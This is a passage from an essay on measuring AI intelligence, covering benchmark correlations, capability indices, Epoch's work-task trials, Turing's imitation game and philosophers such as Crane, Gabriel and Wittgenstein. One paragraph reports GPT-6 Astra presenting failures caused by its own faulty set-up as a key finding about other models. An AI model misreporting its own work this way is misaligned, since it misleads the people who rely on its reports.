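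Earlier studies of language models disagreed about the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023. Ilić found a single general factor, while Burnell and colleagues found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. According to the blog, this conflict suggests that the studies did not meet the conditions for factor analysis, such as a wide enough range of tests. The models in those studies are now several generations old, so the results are useful mainly as a warning that the number of factors depends on what goes into the analysis.

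Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for a large first component in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, but developers work on each one separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. AI has at times resembled each world. AlphaGo played go better than any person but could do nothing else, whereas early large language models, trained only to predict the next piece of text, overtook specialised systems on one language task after another.

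Thomson made a similar objection to Spearman, showing that many separate abilities could produce the same correlations as a single general one. The contingent explanation is easier to believe for models than Thomson's was for schoolboys. No one had shaped the schoolboys' abilities to suit Spearman's tests, whereas developers know which benchmarks their customers look at and can build models to do well on them.

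### How progress over time inflates the correlations

Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Among children of the same age, the correlation largely disappears. Samples that mix older and newer AI models have the same problem, because the newer models are better at nearly everything.

Suppose that developers improve two abilities through separate work, and that the average score on each rises by 10 points a year. Among models from the same year, scores on each ability have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the two scores are uncorrelated. The correlation between the abilities then rises as we include models from more years.

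| Models in the sample | Variance from the trend | Variance within a year | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Two successive years | 25 | 25 | 0.50 |
| Five successive years | 200 | 25 | 0.89 |

The correlation between the two abilities equals the trend's share of the total variance. When the models span five years, the correlation is higher than any in Spearman's table, even though the abilities have nothing in common except that people were working on both.

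Models released years apart will rank in a similar order on almost any test. Epoch AI warns about this in its comparison of benchmarks, which includes one set of results for models from 2019 to 2025. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found strong positive correlations across 14 benchmarks in a sample of 39 models from the same period. Krakauer's analysis sensibly treats time as a dimension of the data, since a general factor from such a sample could largely reflect the models' release dates.

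The index has the same weakness when used to compare leading models. On the original scale, GPT-5 was more than one unit above GPT-4, but the ten best models were all within about 0.2 units of each other, which is about four months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues measured. Much of the variation the index explains is between older and newer models. Two models released in the same month can easily differ more in their specialities than in their overall scores.

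Models are also less independent of one another than people are. Developers train them on much of the same text, with similar methods, and often build a new model from an older one. A sample of 179 models therefore contains much less information about how abilities can combine than a sample of 179 people would. Skill in mathematics and skill in programming may go together in any possible machine, or only in machines trained on internet text and then on problems with checkable answers.

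The correlations are still good evidence that some models are more capable overall than others. A model from 2026 beats one from 2020 on practically every test, so hardly any choice of weights would change their order. But to find out whether the abilities share a cause, researchers need to change one and see what happens to the others. Epoch AI suggests using an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for and checking whether scores on it follow the general component. This is difficult because outsiders do not know what the models saw in training. Developers are spending heavily on training tasks for particular industries, which would be odd if improving one ability improved them all. However, such training might still carry over well to other tasks.

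### Two models with nearly the same score

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174 on the index, as Bogaart and colleagues report. About a week later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied it. If the index measured everything important about a model, the two should do about equally well at most tasks.

Epoch had recently built a test from its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe its first round, held in October. Epoch gave six models eleven tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help. Staff graded the results against the standard they apply to each other's work.

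*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in this round met the standard for an employee on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable 5.2. In October, the previous leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic had tied at 65 per cent. If the two rounds are comparable, both companies' new models improved on the index, but only Anthropic's improved at this work.

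Other composite scores rank Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in different orders. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Fable first overall and Astra second, but puts Astra ahead at building interactive 3D scenes and at robotics. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, but call it bad at software engineering.

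| Measure | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 174 | about the same |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | first | second |
| GDPx | lower | first |
| Epoch's work tasks | 82% | 65% |
| Interactive 3D scenes | 1271 | 1318 |
| Robotics | 75 | 79 |

GDPx has 206 tasks in eleven fields where Kan and colleagues expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, finance and AI research itself. They deliberately left out government and real estate, and they consider it a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy. An economist who wanted to know how AI will affect employment could reasonably choose fields that way. Neither model is better than the other at everything, so which is more intelligent depends on how much weight each ability is given, and these testers chose different weights for defensible reasons.

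The Remote Labor Index tests models on real freelance work, which Epoch AI describes as multimedia projects that take people several days. A model succeeds when judges find its work at least as good as a human professional's. When the test came out in October 2025, the best model succeeded in 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent each for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Those two had also tied on the capabilities index, at 169, so in their case the single number correctly indicated that they would do about equally well on this test.

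A five-point rise on the index accompanied a doubling of successful projects. One likely reason is that a project fails if any essential part of it fails. If a project has ten steps and a model gets each one right 86 per cent of the time, it will complete 22 per cent of such projects. If its reliability on each step rises to 92 per cent, it will complete 43 per cent. A modest gain on benchmarks of short questions can therefore mean many more finished projects, and a model can look close to human on such benchmarks while still failing most projects.

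### Jaggedness

AI models have also solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs of points in a plane lying exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. Three points can form a triangle with three such pairs, and four can form a rhombus with five. The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026 and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model of that name scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely difficult problems. Anthropic reports that before its release Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and took 30 hours to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check.

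GPT-6 Astra also took part in Epoch's October test, in which it ran a small experiment on other AI models (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). It allowed them so little text that in 22 per cent of runs they could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own set-up had caused them. Few research assistants could solve a FrontierMath problem from the hardest tier, but a careful one would have noticed that something was wrong with the experiment.

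Hong and colleagues found that models did better when a task was clearly defined, as in coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to pick up a pattern from examples or use judgement. For example, Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. The finding fits the results in mathematics, where the problem is usually exact and a proof is either valid or not. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits GPT-6.2 Astra with very high intelligence but very low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted. Someone with a broader idea of intelligence would count that trouble as a lack of intelligence. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) also reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI".

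Some of the jaggedness comes from how people choose tests. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its work test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If testers remove each task that a model masters, models will always fail the ones that remain. Epoch suspects a similar effect among benchmarks, since people pay more attention to those where the best models do badly. Other habits make models look more capable than they are. Developers prefer benchmarks that are easy to grade, which favours well-defined tasks, and they sometimes train models with the test in mind.

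Even an imperfect sample of tasks is enough to show that neither people nor current models are better at everything. Models far exceed nearly everyone at research mathematics, but ordinary professionals still do better than models at much everyday work.

For the same reason, Epoch could not just add people to its index. Its method gives each benchmark a single difficulty, which has to be the same for every model and person. In July 2026 the best models were failing most of the ARC-AGI-3 games, all of which people can solve, but they were already ahead of almost everyone on advanced mathematics. No single position for people on the scale fits both results. We can therefore use Fable 5.2's score of 174 to compare it with other models, but not with people. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) presents the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's argument that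 researchers still lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition and could adapt those that psychologists use with babies and animals.

### Profiles that use people as the reference

A different approach is to measure a model against a list of human abilities. In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed defining AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, vision and several kinds of memory, from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence and weighted them equally. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 57. GPT-5 did well in the areas that rely on knowledge and very badly at storing new long-term memories.

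A model's scores on the separate abilities are more useful than the total. Psychologists distinguish these abilities because people differ in them, and their theory does not imply that each should count for a tenth of the total. The total also depends on how the abilities are divided. A model with full marks in everything except storing long-term memories, where it had none, would score 90 per cent. If storing and retrieving memories counted as one ability, with each half weighted equally, the same model would score 94 per cent. And because the score for each ability is capped at the level of a well-educated adult, a model gets no extra credit for mathematics that no adult can do. The total can therefore measure progress towards the human level, but not how far a model has passed it.

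Adding up the ten scores also assumes that strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. A reader commenting on Hong and colleagues' article cites a scoring method that penalises uneven profiles, under which GPT-5 falls from 57 per cent to about 24. The reader also compares the 57 per cent with GPT-5's score of 1.7 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. When a task needs all ten abilities at once, one weak ability can ruin the result however good the others are, so an average is the wrong summary. But the missing memory may hardly matter for a task that needs only mathematics.

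Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2025) score models on separate scales instead of giving each one a single total. They wrote 18 rubrics for what a question can demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a particular field or an understanding of what other people think. A language model then uses the rubrics to rate how strongly each of thousands of questions makes each demand. The researchers estimate a model's level on each scale from how its success falls as the demand rises. They tested 15 language models on 63 tasks. The ratings predicted whether a model would get an individual question right more accurately than methods that learn directly from the text of the questions, especially on unfamiliar kinds of task.

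Using separate scales avoids having to decide how to weigh logic against general knowledge. People must still decide which demands to list and what counts as a higher level of each. Zhou and colleagues wrote their rubrics with human abilities in mind, so a machine could be very good at something that none of the 18 scales measures.

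## Intelligence as a judgement people make

Every intelligence score for people, animals or machines depends on someone's choice of which tasks to count. A defender of the capacity view can treat this as a practical difficulty, like deciding where in a room to hang a thermometer. On one form of the human-concept view, though, the choice is part of what "intelligent" means, because when we call something intelligent we are partly reporting our own reaction or standard. Alan Turing suggested something like this in 1948, two years before he published his test for thinking machines.

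### Turing's chess experiment

Turing ended *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, with a section called "Intelligence as an emotional concept". He wrote that whether we regard an object as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the object's properties. One person may therefore call a machine intelligent while another, who has found out its rules and can predict its behaviour, is little tempted to.

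Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, highlights the experiment Turing described next. Programmable computers were hardly available, so he used a "paper machine", a person who works through a program's rules with pencil and paper. Two rather poor chess players, A and C, communicate their moves between two rooms. C plays either against A or against the paper machine, which a third man, B, operates. Turing had tried something similar, and reported that C "may find it quite difficult to tell" which opponent he has. He also said playing such a machine feels like pitting one's wits against something alive. B has much less reason to feel this, because he carries out every step of the rules himself.

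Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, extended the game from chess to conversation. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead him. Then a computer takes the man's place and has to pass for human. It does well if it fools the interrogator as often as the man did. If the man succeeded in 30 games out of 100, the computer needs only 30, even though the interrogator would identify it correctly in the other 70.

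### Proudfoot's reading of the game

Proudfoot rejects the most common reading of Turing's test, that it tests behaviour on the principle that whatever acts like a thinker is one. Proudfoot also rejects the reading that it looks for evidence that a machine's inner processes resemble ours. Turing could have tested behaviour by setting the machine a series of tasks, but he hid it, gave it a human rival, and scored the interrogator, who might be gullible. He wasn't looking for clues to the machine's inner workings either. In a 1952 radio discussion, the mathematician Max Newman took the rules to mean that nobody may "go behind the scenes" to criticise the machine's method, and Proudfoot says Turing agreed. Turing remarked that once we can see cause and effect at work in a brain, we stop regarding the process as thinking and see only "unimaginative donkey-work".

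Proudfoot proposes that Turing meant what philosophers now call a response-dependent concept, one whose application depends partly on how suitable observers react. The usual example is colour. On a response-dependent account, a thing is red if and only if it looks red to people with normal eyesight in normal light. Proudfoot reaches a similar account of intelligence in four steps:

1. Replace "red" with "intelligent". Something is intelligent if and only if it appears intelligent to normal people in normal conditions.
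2. Remove "only if". Turing allowed that an intelligent machine might fail his game, so success is enough for intelligence but not necessary.
3. Specify the people and the conditions. The people are average interrogators, with no expertise in machines, and the conditions are an imitation game in which they can raise almost any topic.
4. Restrict the account to the actual world. We can imagine a machine that passes by looking up a stored reply to every possible conversation, but nobody could build one. Newman pointed out that even a machine that found the best chess move by checking every variation would take thousands of millions of years.

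On this view, a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game.

In *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022), Proudfoot answers the objection that this makes intelligence a matter of opinion by arguing that the game screens out personal bias. The interrogator cannot see the machine, so its looks do not count against it. An interrogator who readily attributes minds to things will attribute one to the human player too, so the tendency gives the machine no advantage. Judges in the Loebner Prize, a yearly chatbot contest, even leaned against the machines, preferring to mistake a person for a machine rather than be fooled by one. Turing also rejected deciding the question by majority opinion, calling it absurd to answer "Can machines think?" with a Gallup poll.

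A weaker point in Proudfoot's case is that Turing's 1948 remark is about when we *regard* something as intelligent, which may not be the same as when it *is* intelligent. The philosopher Peter Millican reads the remark as a warning about a prejudice we should try to overcome. But Turing's later imitation game depends on the interrogator's reaction, which would be an odd thing to rely on if he thought such reactions misled us.

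### Red or water

Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, agrees that Turing thought of intelligence as response-dependent, but distinguishes two ways a concept can depend on responses. Perhaps being red is just looking red to the right people in the right light. People first picked out water by its look, feel and taste, but being H2O is what makes it water, so a different liquid that looked and tasted the same would not be water. Wheeler argues that Proudfoot treats intelligence like red, because she denies that a machine's inner computation could be evidence of it. He thinks Turing's view works better if intelligence is like water, with some pattern of computation in the place of H2O.

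Wheeler has two objections to the comparison with red. First, suppose an AI researcher understands a program so well that she refuses to call it intelligent. Turing would have thought her mistaken, but if intelligence is like red, her only mistake is to disagree with people who know less than she does. If intelligence is like water, she can be wrong about its underlying nature. The second objection is that the comparison with red makes the explanation of intelligence circular. We can explain red by sensations of red, which are not red things, but an interrogator needs intelligence to judge that a machine is intelligent.

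Wheeler calls the circularity a threat, not a refutation. It may be harmless, because Proudfoot's criterion applies only to computers, and we can find average human interrogators without first deciding what makes them intelligent. The objection about experts is stronger, but it is also a problem for Wheeler. Chemists are the best judges of what is water, so if intelligence had a hidden computational nature, experts on machines should eventually be the best judges of it, yet Turing kept them out of the game. Proudfoot's reading fits the game better, but Wheeler's gives Turing a more plausible theory.

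The choice between them also affects whether machines could pass us. If intelligence is like water, human reactions are only evidence of it, and machines might have more of it than we do, as the capacity view holds. Researchers might also find that the word doesn't refer to a single thing, just as mineralogists discovered that "jade" refers to two different minerals. If intelligence is like red, Turing's game can't measure anything above the human level. The best a machine can do is be taken for a person, and one that multiplied ten-digit numbers instantly would be recognized as a machine. We could instead ask interrogators which of two contestants seems more intelligent, but average people often can't tell a great mathematician from a confident crank.

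### Crane's argument and its debt to Ryle

In an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, the philosopher Tim Crane denies that intelligence has a hidden nature. He argues that "intelligent" is an evaluative word, like "rational" or "moral", which we use to assess how someone performs a cognitive task. People can think unintelligently and still be thinking. The assessment also depends on context. Someone who is poor at mathematics may understand other people well, and we call this emotional intelligence without expecting psychologists to discover its deep nature. In Crane's view, people who equate intelligence with performance on IQ tests have only chosen a narrow meaning for the word.

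Crane accepts that scientists can study human cognitive capacities, but thinks there is no further question about what intelligence is. He concludes that no single scale could rank people, machines and animals, with the philosopher David Chalmers at the top and a bacterium at the bottom. He also concludes that there is no such thing as Bostrom's superintelligence or the singularity, the moment when self-improving machines are supposed to surpass people.

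Crane credits the philosopher Gilbert Ryle with the point that people can theorise intelligently or unintelligently. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle attacked the idea that an action is intelligent because of an act of thinking that comes before it. If a chess player moved intelligently only when she first considered what to do, the considering would have to be intelligent too, since she could do it stupidly. That would require an earlier act of considering, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that to act intelligently is to do one thing in a certain way, as when someone drives carefully and the care is not a separate part of the driving.

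Ryle's argument shows that intelligence cannot always come from earlier intelligent thinking. It leaves open whether intelligent performances have a common cause in the brain, because a mechanism can make someone perform well without itself being clever or stupid. One bullseye could be luck, so Ryle says we judge a marksman's skill by watching whether he can hit the target again when the wind or the range changes. On this account, calling someone skilful makes a claim that further shots can confirm or refute, and one marksman can be more skilful than another.

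### Whether an evaluative word can have a scale

A word can express a human standard and still describe something that scientists can explain. Farmers call soil fertile because they want crops, and chemists can say what makes it fertile. Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, calls intelligence a "thick" concept, the philosophers' term for one that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone courageous, for example, praises them and implies that they faced danger.

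Evaluative words also allow comparisons. One argument can be more rational than another, and one person more moral. If Ann beats Ben at every cognitive task, it would be strange to deny that she is more intelligent just because the word expresses approval. So even if "intelligent" is evaluative, some things may still be more intelligent than others.

Soils can't be ranked in a single order of fertility because crops need different things. Blueberries thrive in acid soil in which cabbages do badly. Crane similarly argues against a single scale of intelligence by pointing out that we call people intelligent for very different abilities. This argument is better than his argument from evaluation. But someone can reject the scale without rejecting superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also reject it, yet they allow that a system may have outstanding general intelligence.

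Another way to answer Crane is to give "intelligence" a new meaning. Western University's *Is Generative Artificial Intelligence Intelligent?* offers a definition that it calls deflationary. Crane uses the same word for his own view, but this definition has the opposite purpose. It removes the word's social and psychological associations so that we can discuss people, animals and machines together. By this definition, a system that can do only one thing has some intelligence if it does that thing flexibly and adapts to its environment. Crane would presumably call this a stipulation, as he does with IQ. But stipulations can be useful. Physicists defined "work" so that a person does no work on a heavy suitcase by holding it still, and they learned a great deal by using that definition. The drawback is that findings about the new quantity may not apply to what people ordinarily mean by the word.

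Much of the forecast about machines can be made without the word "intelligent". Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that are better than people at designing machines, and engineers could check for that without deciding whether the machines are intelligent. Likewise, whether a proof is valid or a chess game is won doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the machine. Crane's argument is stronger for tasks such as giving wise advice or being good company, where it is hard to find any standard apart from human judgement.

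If "intelligent" only sums up how well a system performs, as his argument suggests, it cannot explain the performance. Each new ability then needs evidence of its own, such as a known correlation with abilities the system already has. This would undermine a common way of predicting what superintelligent machines could do. People sometimes reason that such a machine could cure ageing, or talk its way out of any confinement, because it would be so intelligent. They are treating intelligence as a resource that lies behind every performance and can be applied to any task.

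### Standards in Zambia, Uganda and Kenya

If "intelligent" expresses a standard, communities that need different things from their members may have different standards. The psychologist Robert Serpell studied the Chewa people of rural Zambia, whose word *nzelu* covers much of what English speakers mean by intelligence, skill and wisdom. He and his colleagues interviewed adults several times about which local children they knew well had *nzelu*. Hunger for Culture's *Intelligence and Schooling*, a review of Serpell's book, reports that adults judged children by whether they could be sent on challenging errands, and by how trustworthy, attentive and cooperative they were. In the Child and Family Blog's *Africanise early childhood education and care (ECEC) & cultural strengths*, Serpell describes *nzelu* as combining social responsibility with the quickness that Western tests emphasise.

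*Is non conformity weird* cites ethnographic research suggesting that many other cultures also associate intelligence in children with obedience and social responsibility. People also disagree about whether intelligence involves quickness. The psychologist Mallory Wober asked Baganda people in Uganda to rate *obugezi*, their concept of intelligence, on a scale from slow to fast. Villagers rated it relatively slow, while city schoolteachers rated it relatively fast.

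A Zambian researcher named Ngenda compared adults' ratings of children's intelligence with the children's scores on a test. Children aged four to six modelled a person in clay and earned points for detail. At an urban preschool, the scores of 60 children correlated at 0.75 with their teacher's ratings. In a rural community, the correlation with parents' ratings was only 0.21. The parents may have been judging something other than the skill the test measures. But each parent rated their own child, so the ratings also had no common standard, which would have lowered the correlation even if the parents were judging that skill.

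Sternberg (2001), in *The relationship between academic and practical intelligence*, studied what children can do rather than what adults call intelligent. In a village in western Kenya, Sternberg, Elena Grigorenko and others tested 85 children aged 12 to 15 on their knowledge of herbal medicines, which the villagers consider important for coping with their environment. Children who knew more about the medicines did no better on tests of academic ability, and did worse on some. This is an exception to the positive correlations that psychologists summarise as g. However, a child who spends more time learning remedies has less time for schoolwork, so the children may have differed in what they had learned rather than in how well they could learn.

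*Is practical intelligence a real ability separate from general intelligence*, published by RIOT IQ, a company that offers IQ tests, criticises other evidence that practical and general intelligence are separate. In one study, scores for practical knowledge did not correlate with verbal intelligence in two groups of elite college students. But the groups averaged 45.3 and 46.2 out of 50 on the verbal test, so their scores could not vary enough to show much of a correlation.

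Results can also depend on the materials testers choose. In another study, Serpell asked Zambian and English schoolchildren to copy shapes. The English children did better with pencil and paper, the Zambian children did better bending strips of wire, and the two groups did equally well with clay. A tester who used only pencils would have concluded that the English children were better at copying shapes in general.

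These studies count against treating the English word, or a Western test, as the standard for everyone. They don't rule out a universal ability, because *nzelu* and "intelligence" may be words for different things that overlap. A defender of the capacity view can study mental quickness and leave social responsibility aside, but then has to explain why quickness should be called intelligence. A machine that proves theorems but can't be trusted with an errand would lack the social responsibility that the Chewa standard also requires.

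### Cave's history of ranking people

In a talk on AI, Cremer (2024) urged listeners to notice "the element of judgement that is fused into the concept" of intelligence. Cave traces how people have used that judgement to justify power. Aristotle held that some people are meant to rule because of their reason, and that those who lack it are slaves by nature. He placed men above women, and people who work with their minds above those who work with their bodies. For much of the next two thousand years, Europeans valued piety more than mental ability and justified rule by divine or inherited right. Arguments like Aristotle's became useful again when republicans wanted to replace hereditary rulers with talented ones, and when European powers wanted to justify conquering other peoples.

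In the nineteenth century, scientists looked for numbers to support the ranking and tried measuring skulls, but the facts did not fit. Francis Galton then set out in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) to show that mental ability is inherited, and later coined the word "eugenics". Alfred Binet developed his test in 1905 for a more limited purpose, to find children who needed special education. American psychologists in the eugenics movement adapted it to rank everybody, and during the First World War they tested 1.75 million army recruits. Carl Brigham used the results in 1923 to rank races, and Cave writes that this work contributed to racial segregation and much stricter immigration laws. Brigham later admitted that his analysis was baseless.

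Cave says that this history does not discredit the whole science of mental testing, and takes no side on whether general intelligence exists. This is right, because people's motives for studying something do not change the facts about it. Early astronomers often worked as astrologers, for example, but that does not affect where the planets are. Brigham's ranking failed because the tests depended heavily on familiarity with American language and culture, which critics could discover without knowing his politics. The history is still a reason to be cautious about the single-scale claim, since many educated people found a single ranking obvious when it put them at the top.

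Cave also suggests that the history helps explain why affluent white men have been the loudest voices on the dangers of superintelligence. They have long justified their position by claiming superior intelligence, so they have the most to lose if something more intelligent appears. This might explain why some people worry more than others, but it is not evidence about whether machines will surpass people or how dangerous they would be if they did.

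## Intelligence as part of a human way of life

Crane treats "intelligent" as an assessment of how someone performs, and a machine might earn a good assessment. A stronger form of the human-concept view holds that mental words describe a whole kind of life, with a body, needs, an upbringing and other people, and that they lose their sense when applied to something that does not live it. If a dog runs across an empty football pitch and nudges a ball over the line, nobody has scored, because a goal requires a match. Similarly, on this view, a machine might produce the same sentence as a person without having had a thought, because it lacks everything that surrounds the sentence in a human life.

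### Gabriel's neo-existentialism

In *Neo-Existentialism* (2018), the German philosopher Markus Gabriel argues for a view of this kind in four steps. He begins by observing that words for the mind differ between periods and languages. In *Diverse Cultures, Universal Capacities* (Li and Gabriel 2022), he points out that the English "mind" has no exact match in German, that the German *Geist* has none in English, and that the Chinese word for a computer means "electric brain".

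Next, Gabriel argues that no single thing in nature corresponds to this vocabulary. People use "the mind" to cover things ranging from wakefulness, which is obviously a state of the body, to the immortal soul, which he thinks nobody has. He lists "intelligent", along with "conscious" and "neurotic", among the words that pick out no single entity. In the IAI interview *Why The Mind Is Not the Brain*, he calls the mind "a historical artefact of misguided philosophical theorising in English".

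In the third step, Gabriel explains why we still group these words together. People have always tried to work out how they differ from lifeless things and from other animals, and they came up with mental words to describe the difference. His examples are a rock and a beetle sitting on it. He uses *Geist* for the capacity to produce such accounts of ourselves, and he thinks all humans share this capacity.

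Finally, what people believe about themselves changes them. Someone who expects God to judge her soul will live differently from someone who thinks she is a clever ape, whereas a false theory of the heart doesn't change the heart. Gabriel's lecture handout *How to Conceive of the Human Mind After Naturalism's Failure* (2016) borrows a comparison from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote that consciousness, like love and money, depends to a surprising extent on the concepts people have of it. Coins, for example, would be only metal discs if people had no concept of money.

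Gabriel accepts that people need brains. In *Markus Gabriel, Le néo-existentialisme*, a review of the French edition, Lavoie (2019) reports that Gabriel compares the brain's role to that of a bicycle in cycling. Nobody can cycle without a bicycle, but a complete description of the bicycle would not cover commuting or the Tour de France.

The first step gives the second little support. People have had many words for heat and many theories about it, all about the same thing. Gabriel also allows that some of what we call mental belongs to the physical universe, so "intelligent" could turn out to name a physical capacity even if "the mind" names nothing. The third step fits some mental words better than others. People may have used "soul" to set themselves apart from animals, but we call crows and octopuses intelligent without feeling that we are misusing the word.

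### Objections from his critics

Gabriel's book includes replies from other philosophers, which Lavoie summarises. Charles Taylor finds the central argument elegant and says he has made similar arguments for decades, but he doubts that "neo-existentialism" is a good name for a tradition that is supposed to include Kant and Hegel. Jocelyn Benoist wants to go further than Gabriel. He asks whether there is any point in saying that the mind exists, and looks for an account that does not define it only by contrast with the world. Jocelyn Maclure, who wrote the introduction, wants Gabriel to say more about how his view compares with its rivals.

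Andrea Kern's objection to Gabriel matters most for intelligence. Gabriel accepts that people are animals, but he also says that their minds consist in picturing themselves as something other than animals. Kern thinks he makes it hard to see how both can be true. She prefers Aristotle's approach, on which each species has its own form of life. Thinking is then how human animals live, much as flying is how swallows live, and a human animal doesn't also need a picture of itself to be a person. Khurana (2025), in *Living by Recognition*, takes the idea in a social direction, arguing that people belong to the human form of life only through their relations with one another.

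Defenders of a scientific view of the mind have a different complaint. Mapping Ignorance's *Does the world exist?* distinguishes between what a thing consists of and which science can describe it. A flowering plant consists only of molecules, but nobody could rewrite botany as quantum mechanics. *Naturalizando a Markus Gabriel* accuses Gabriel of confusing these two questions. The criticism seems right about the cycling example. We can't deduce the Tour de France from the design of a bicycle, but the race still consists of physical people on physical bicycles.

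### What Gabriel has said about machines

Gabriel's thesis does not settle whether machines are intelligent, and his answer has changed. In *The Paradox of Self-Consciousness* (Gabriel, 2019), he defined intelligence as the capacity to solve a given problem in a given amount of time, so whoever solves it faster is more intelligent. He left open whether a machine could be intelligent, since that depends on what it would mean for a machine to *have* a problem. By 2022 his definition mentioned only animals. Without that restriction, it would be a version of the capacity view and raise the usual difficulty of comparing two systems that are each faster at different problems.

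In *Could a Robot be Conscious?* (2021), he wrote that AI only seems intelligent because people project their own intelligence onto it. The next year he told Li that a chess computer is a model of a chess player, as Google Maps is a model of the Black Forest, and does not itself play chess. He said it would be a mistake to confuse either model with the real thing. He expected no technological limits to such models any time soon. He even said that people were already becoming superintelligent, because machines help them solve their problems faster.

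By 2026 Gabriel was describing AI very differently. In a newspaper extract from his book *Ethische Intelligenz*, Gabriel (2026) writes that AI systems see into human feelings more deeply than we do, and "know" us better than all psychotherapists, neuroscientists and social scientists combined. He compares philosophers who draw lines that AI will supposedly never cross to people chanting desperate spells. Lüber (2026), in *Does the world even exist?*, reports that Gabriel considers language models capable of emotional intelligence. In the Gulbenkian Foundation's *Subjectivity is as real as the moon and the Lisbon earthquake* (2026), Gabriel agrees that AI is developing subjectivity, which he calls "distributed" because it is spread across networks instead of belonging to one body.

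His reason for the change comes from the same tradition as his earlier scepticism. He credits Ludwig Wittgenstein with seeing that language expresses our form of life. A couple arguing about who takes out the rubbish are also telling each other how they feel, and a system trained on enough such arguments can learn to recognise this. The one limit he keeps is that AI can only simulate the part of a relationship that depends on touch, glances and bodily feeling. His comparison with psychotherapists is extravagant, and he does not support it with any test of whether AI understands patients better than therapists do.

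### Wittgenstein on what we can call thinking

In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein remarks that we can say that something has sensations, sees, or is conscious only if it is a living human being, or resembles or behaves like one. He says much the same about thinking. In his view, the objection that a machine surely cannot think reflects how we use the word "think" and is not an empirical statement. He adds that we also say that dolls, and perhaps ghosts, think.

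The argument behind these remarks starts with how children learn words about the mind. When a child falls and cries, adults teach her to say that it hurts. The word "pain" replaces the cry, so it is tied from the start to bodies that get injured and to people who come to help. This is why we can easily imagine that a wriggling fly is in pain but find it hard to imagine that a stone is.

Other words depend on much more than an injury and a cry. A dog can believe its master is at the door, but Wittgenstein asks whether it can believe its master will come the day after tomorrow. He also doubts that a dog could pretend to be in pain. We might train one to howl when nothing is wrong, but the howling would lack the surroundings that make it a pretence. He says hope is a feature of the complicated form of life of those who have mastered a language. By "form of life" he means the shared human activities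 in which words have their use.

If "intelligent" works like "hope", we could not separate intelligence from human life, measure it, and then find more of it in a machine. That would undermine the idea that intelligence is a universal quantity, but it would not show that machines are unintelligent. Wittgenstein's remark covers whatever behaves like a living human being, and he does not say how close the likeness has to be. A chatbot resembles a person in conversation, but it has had no childhood and has no home life.

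Uses of words also change. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did long calculations by hand, and few people now think an electronic computer computes only in a figurative sense. Turing expected the use of "think" to change in the same way by 2000. A defender of the argument can reply that calculation was always easy to separate from the rest of life, while hope and grief are not. Intelligence is harder to separate than calculation but easier than hope or grief, which may be why people disagree about it.

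### Bodies and things that matter

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, unlike Wittgenstein, made predictions about what machines could do. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he attacked the AI of his day, in which programmers tried to capture intelligence in explicit facts and rules. He argued that people understand things against a background of skills that nobody could write down in full. A list of parts will not define a chair, for example, because some chairs have no legs and some have no back. We recognise a chair because we have bodies that get tired and bend at the knee, and because we know about tables, meals and lectures.

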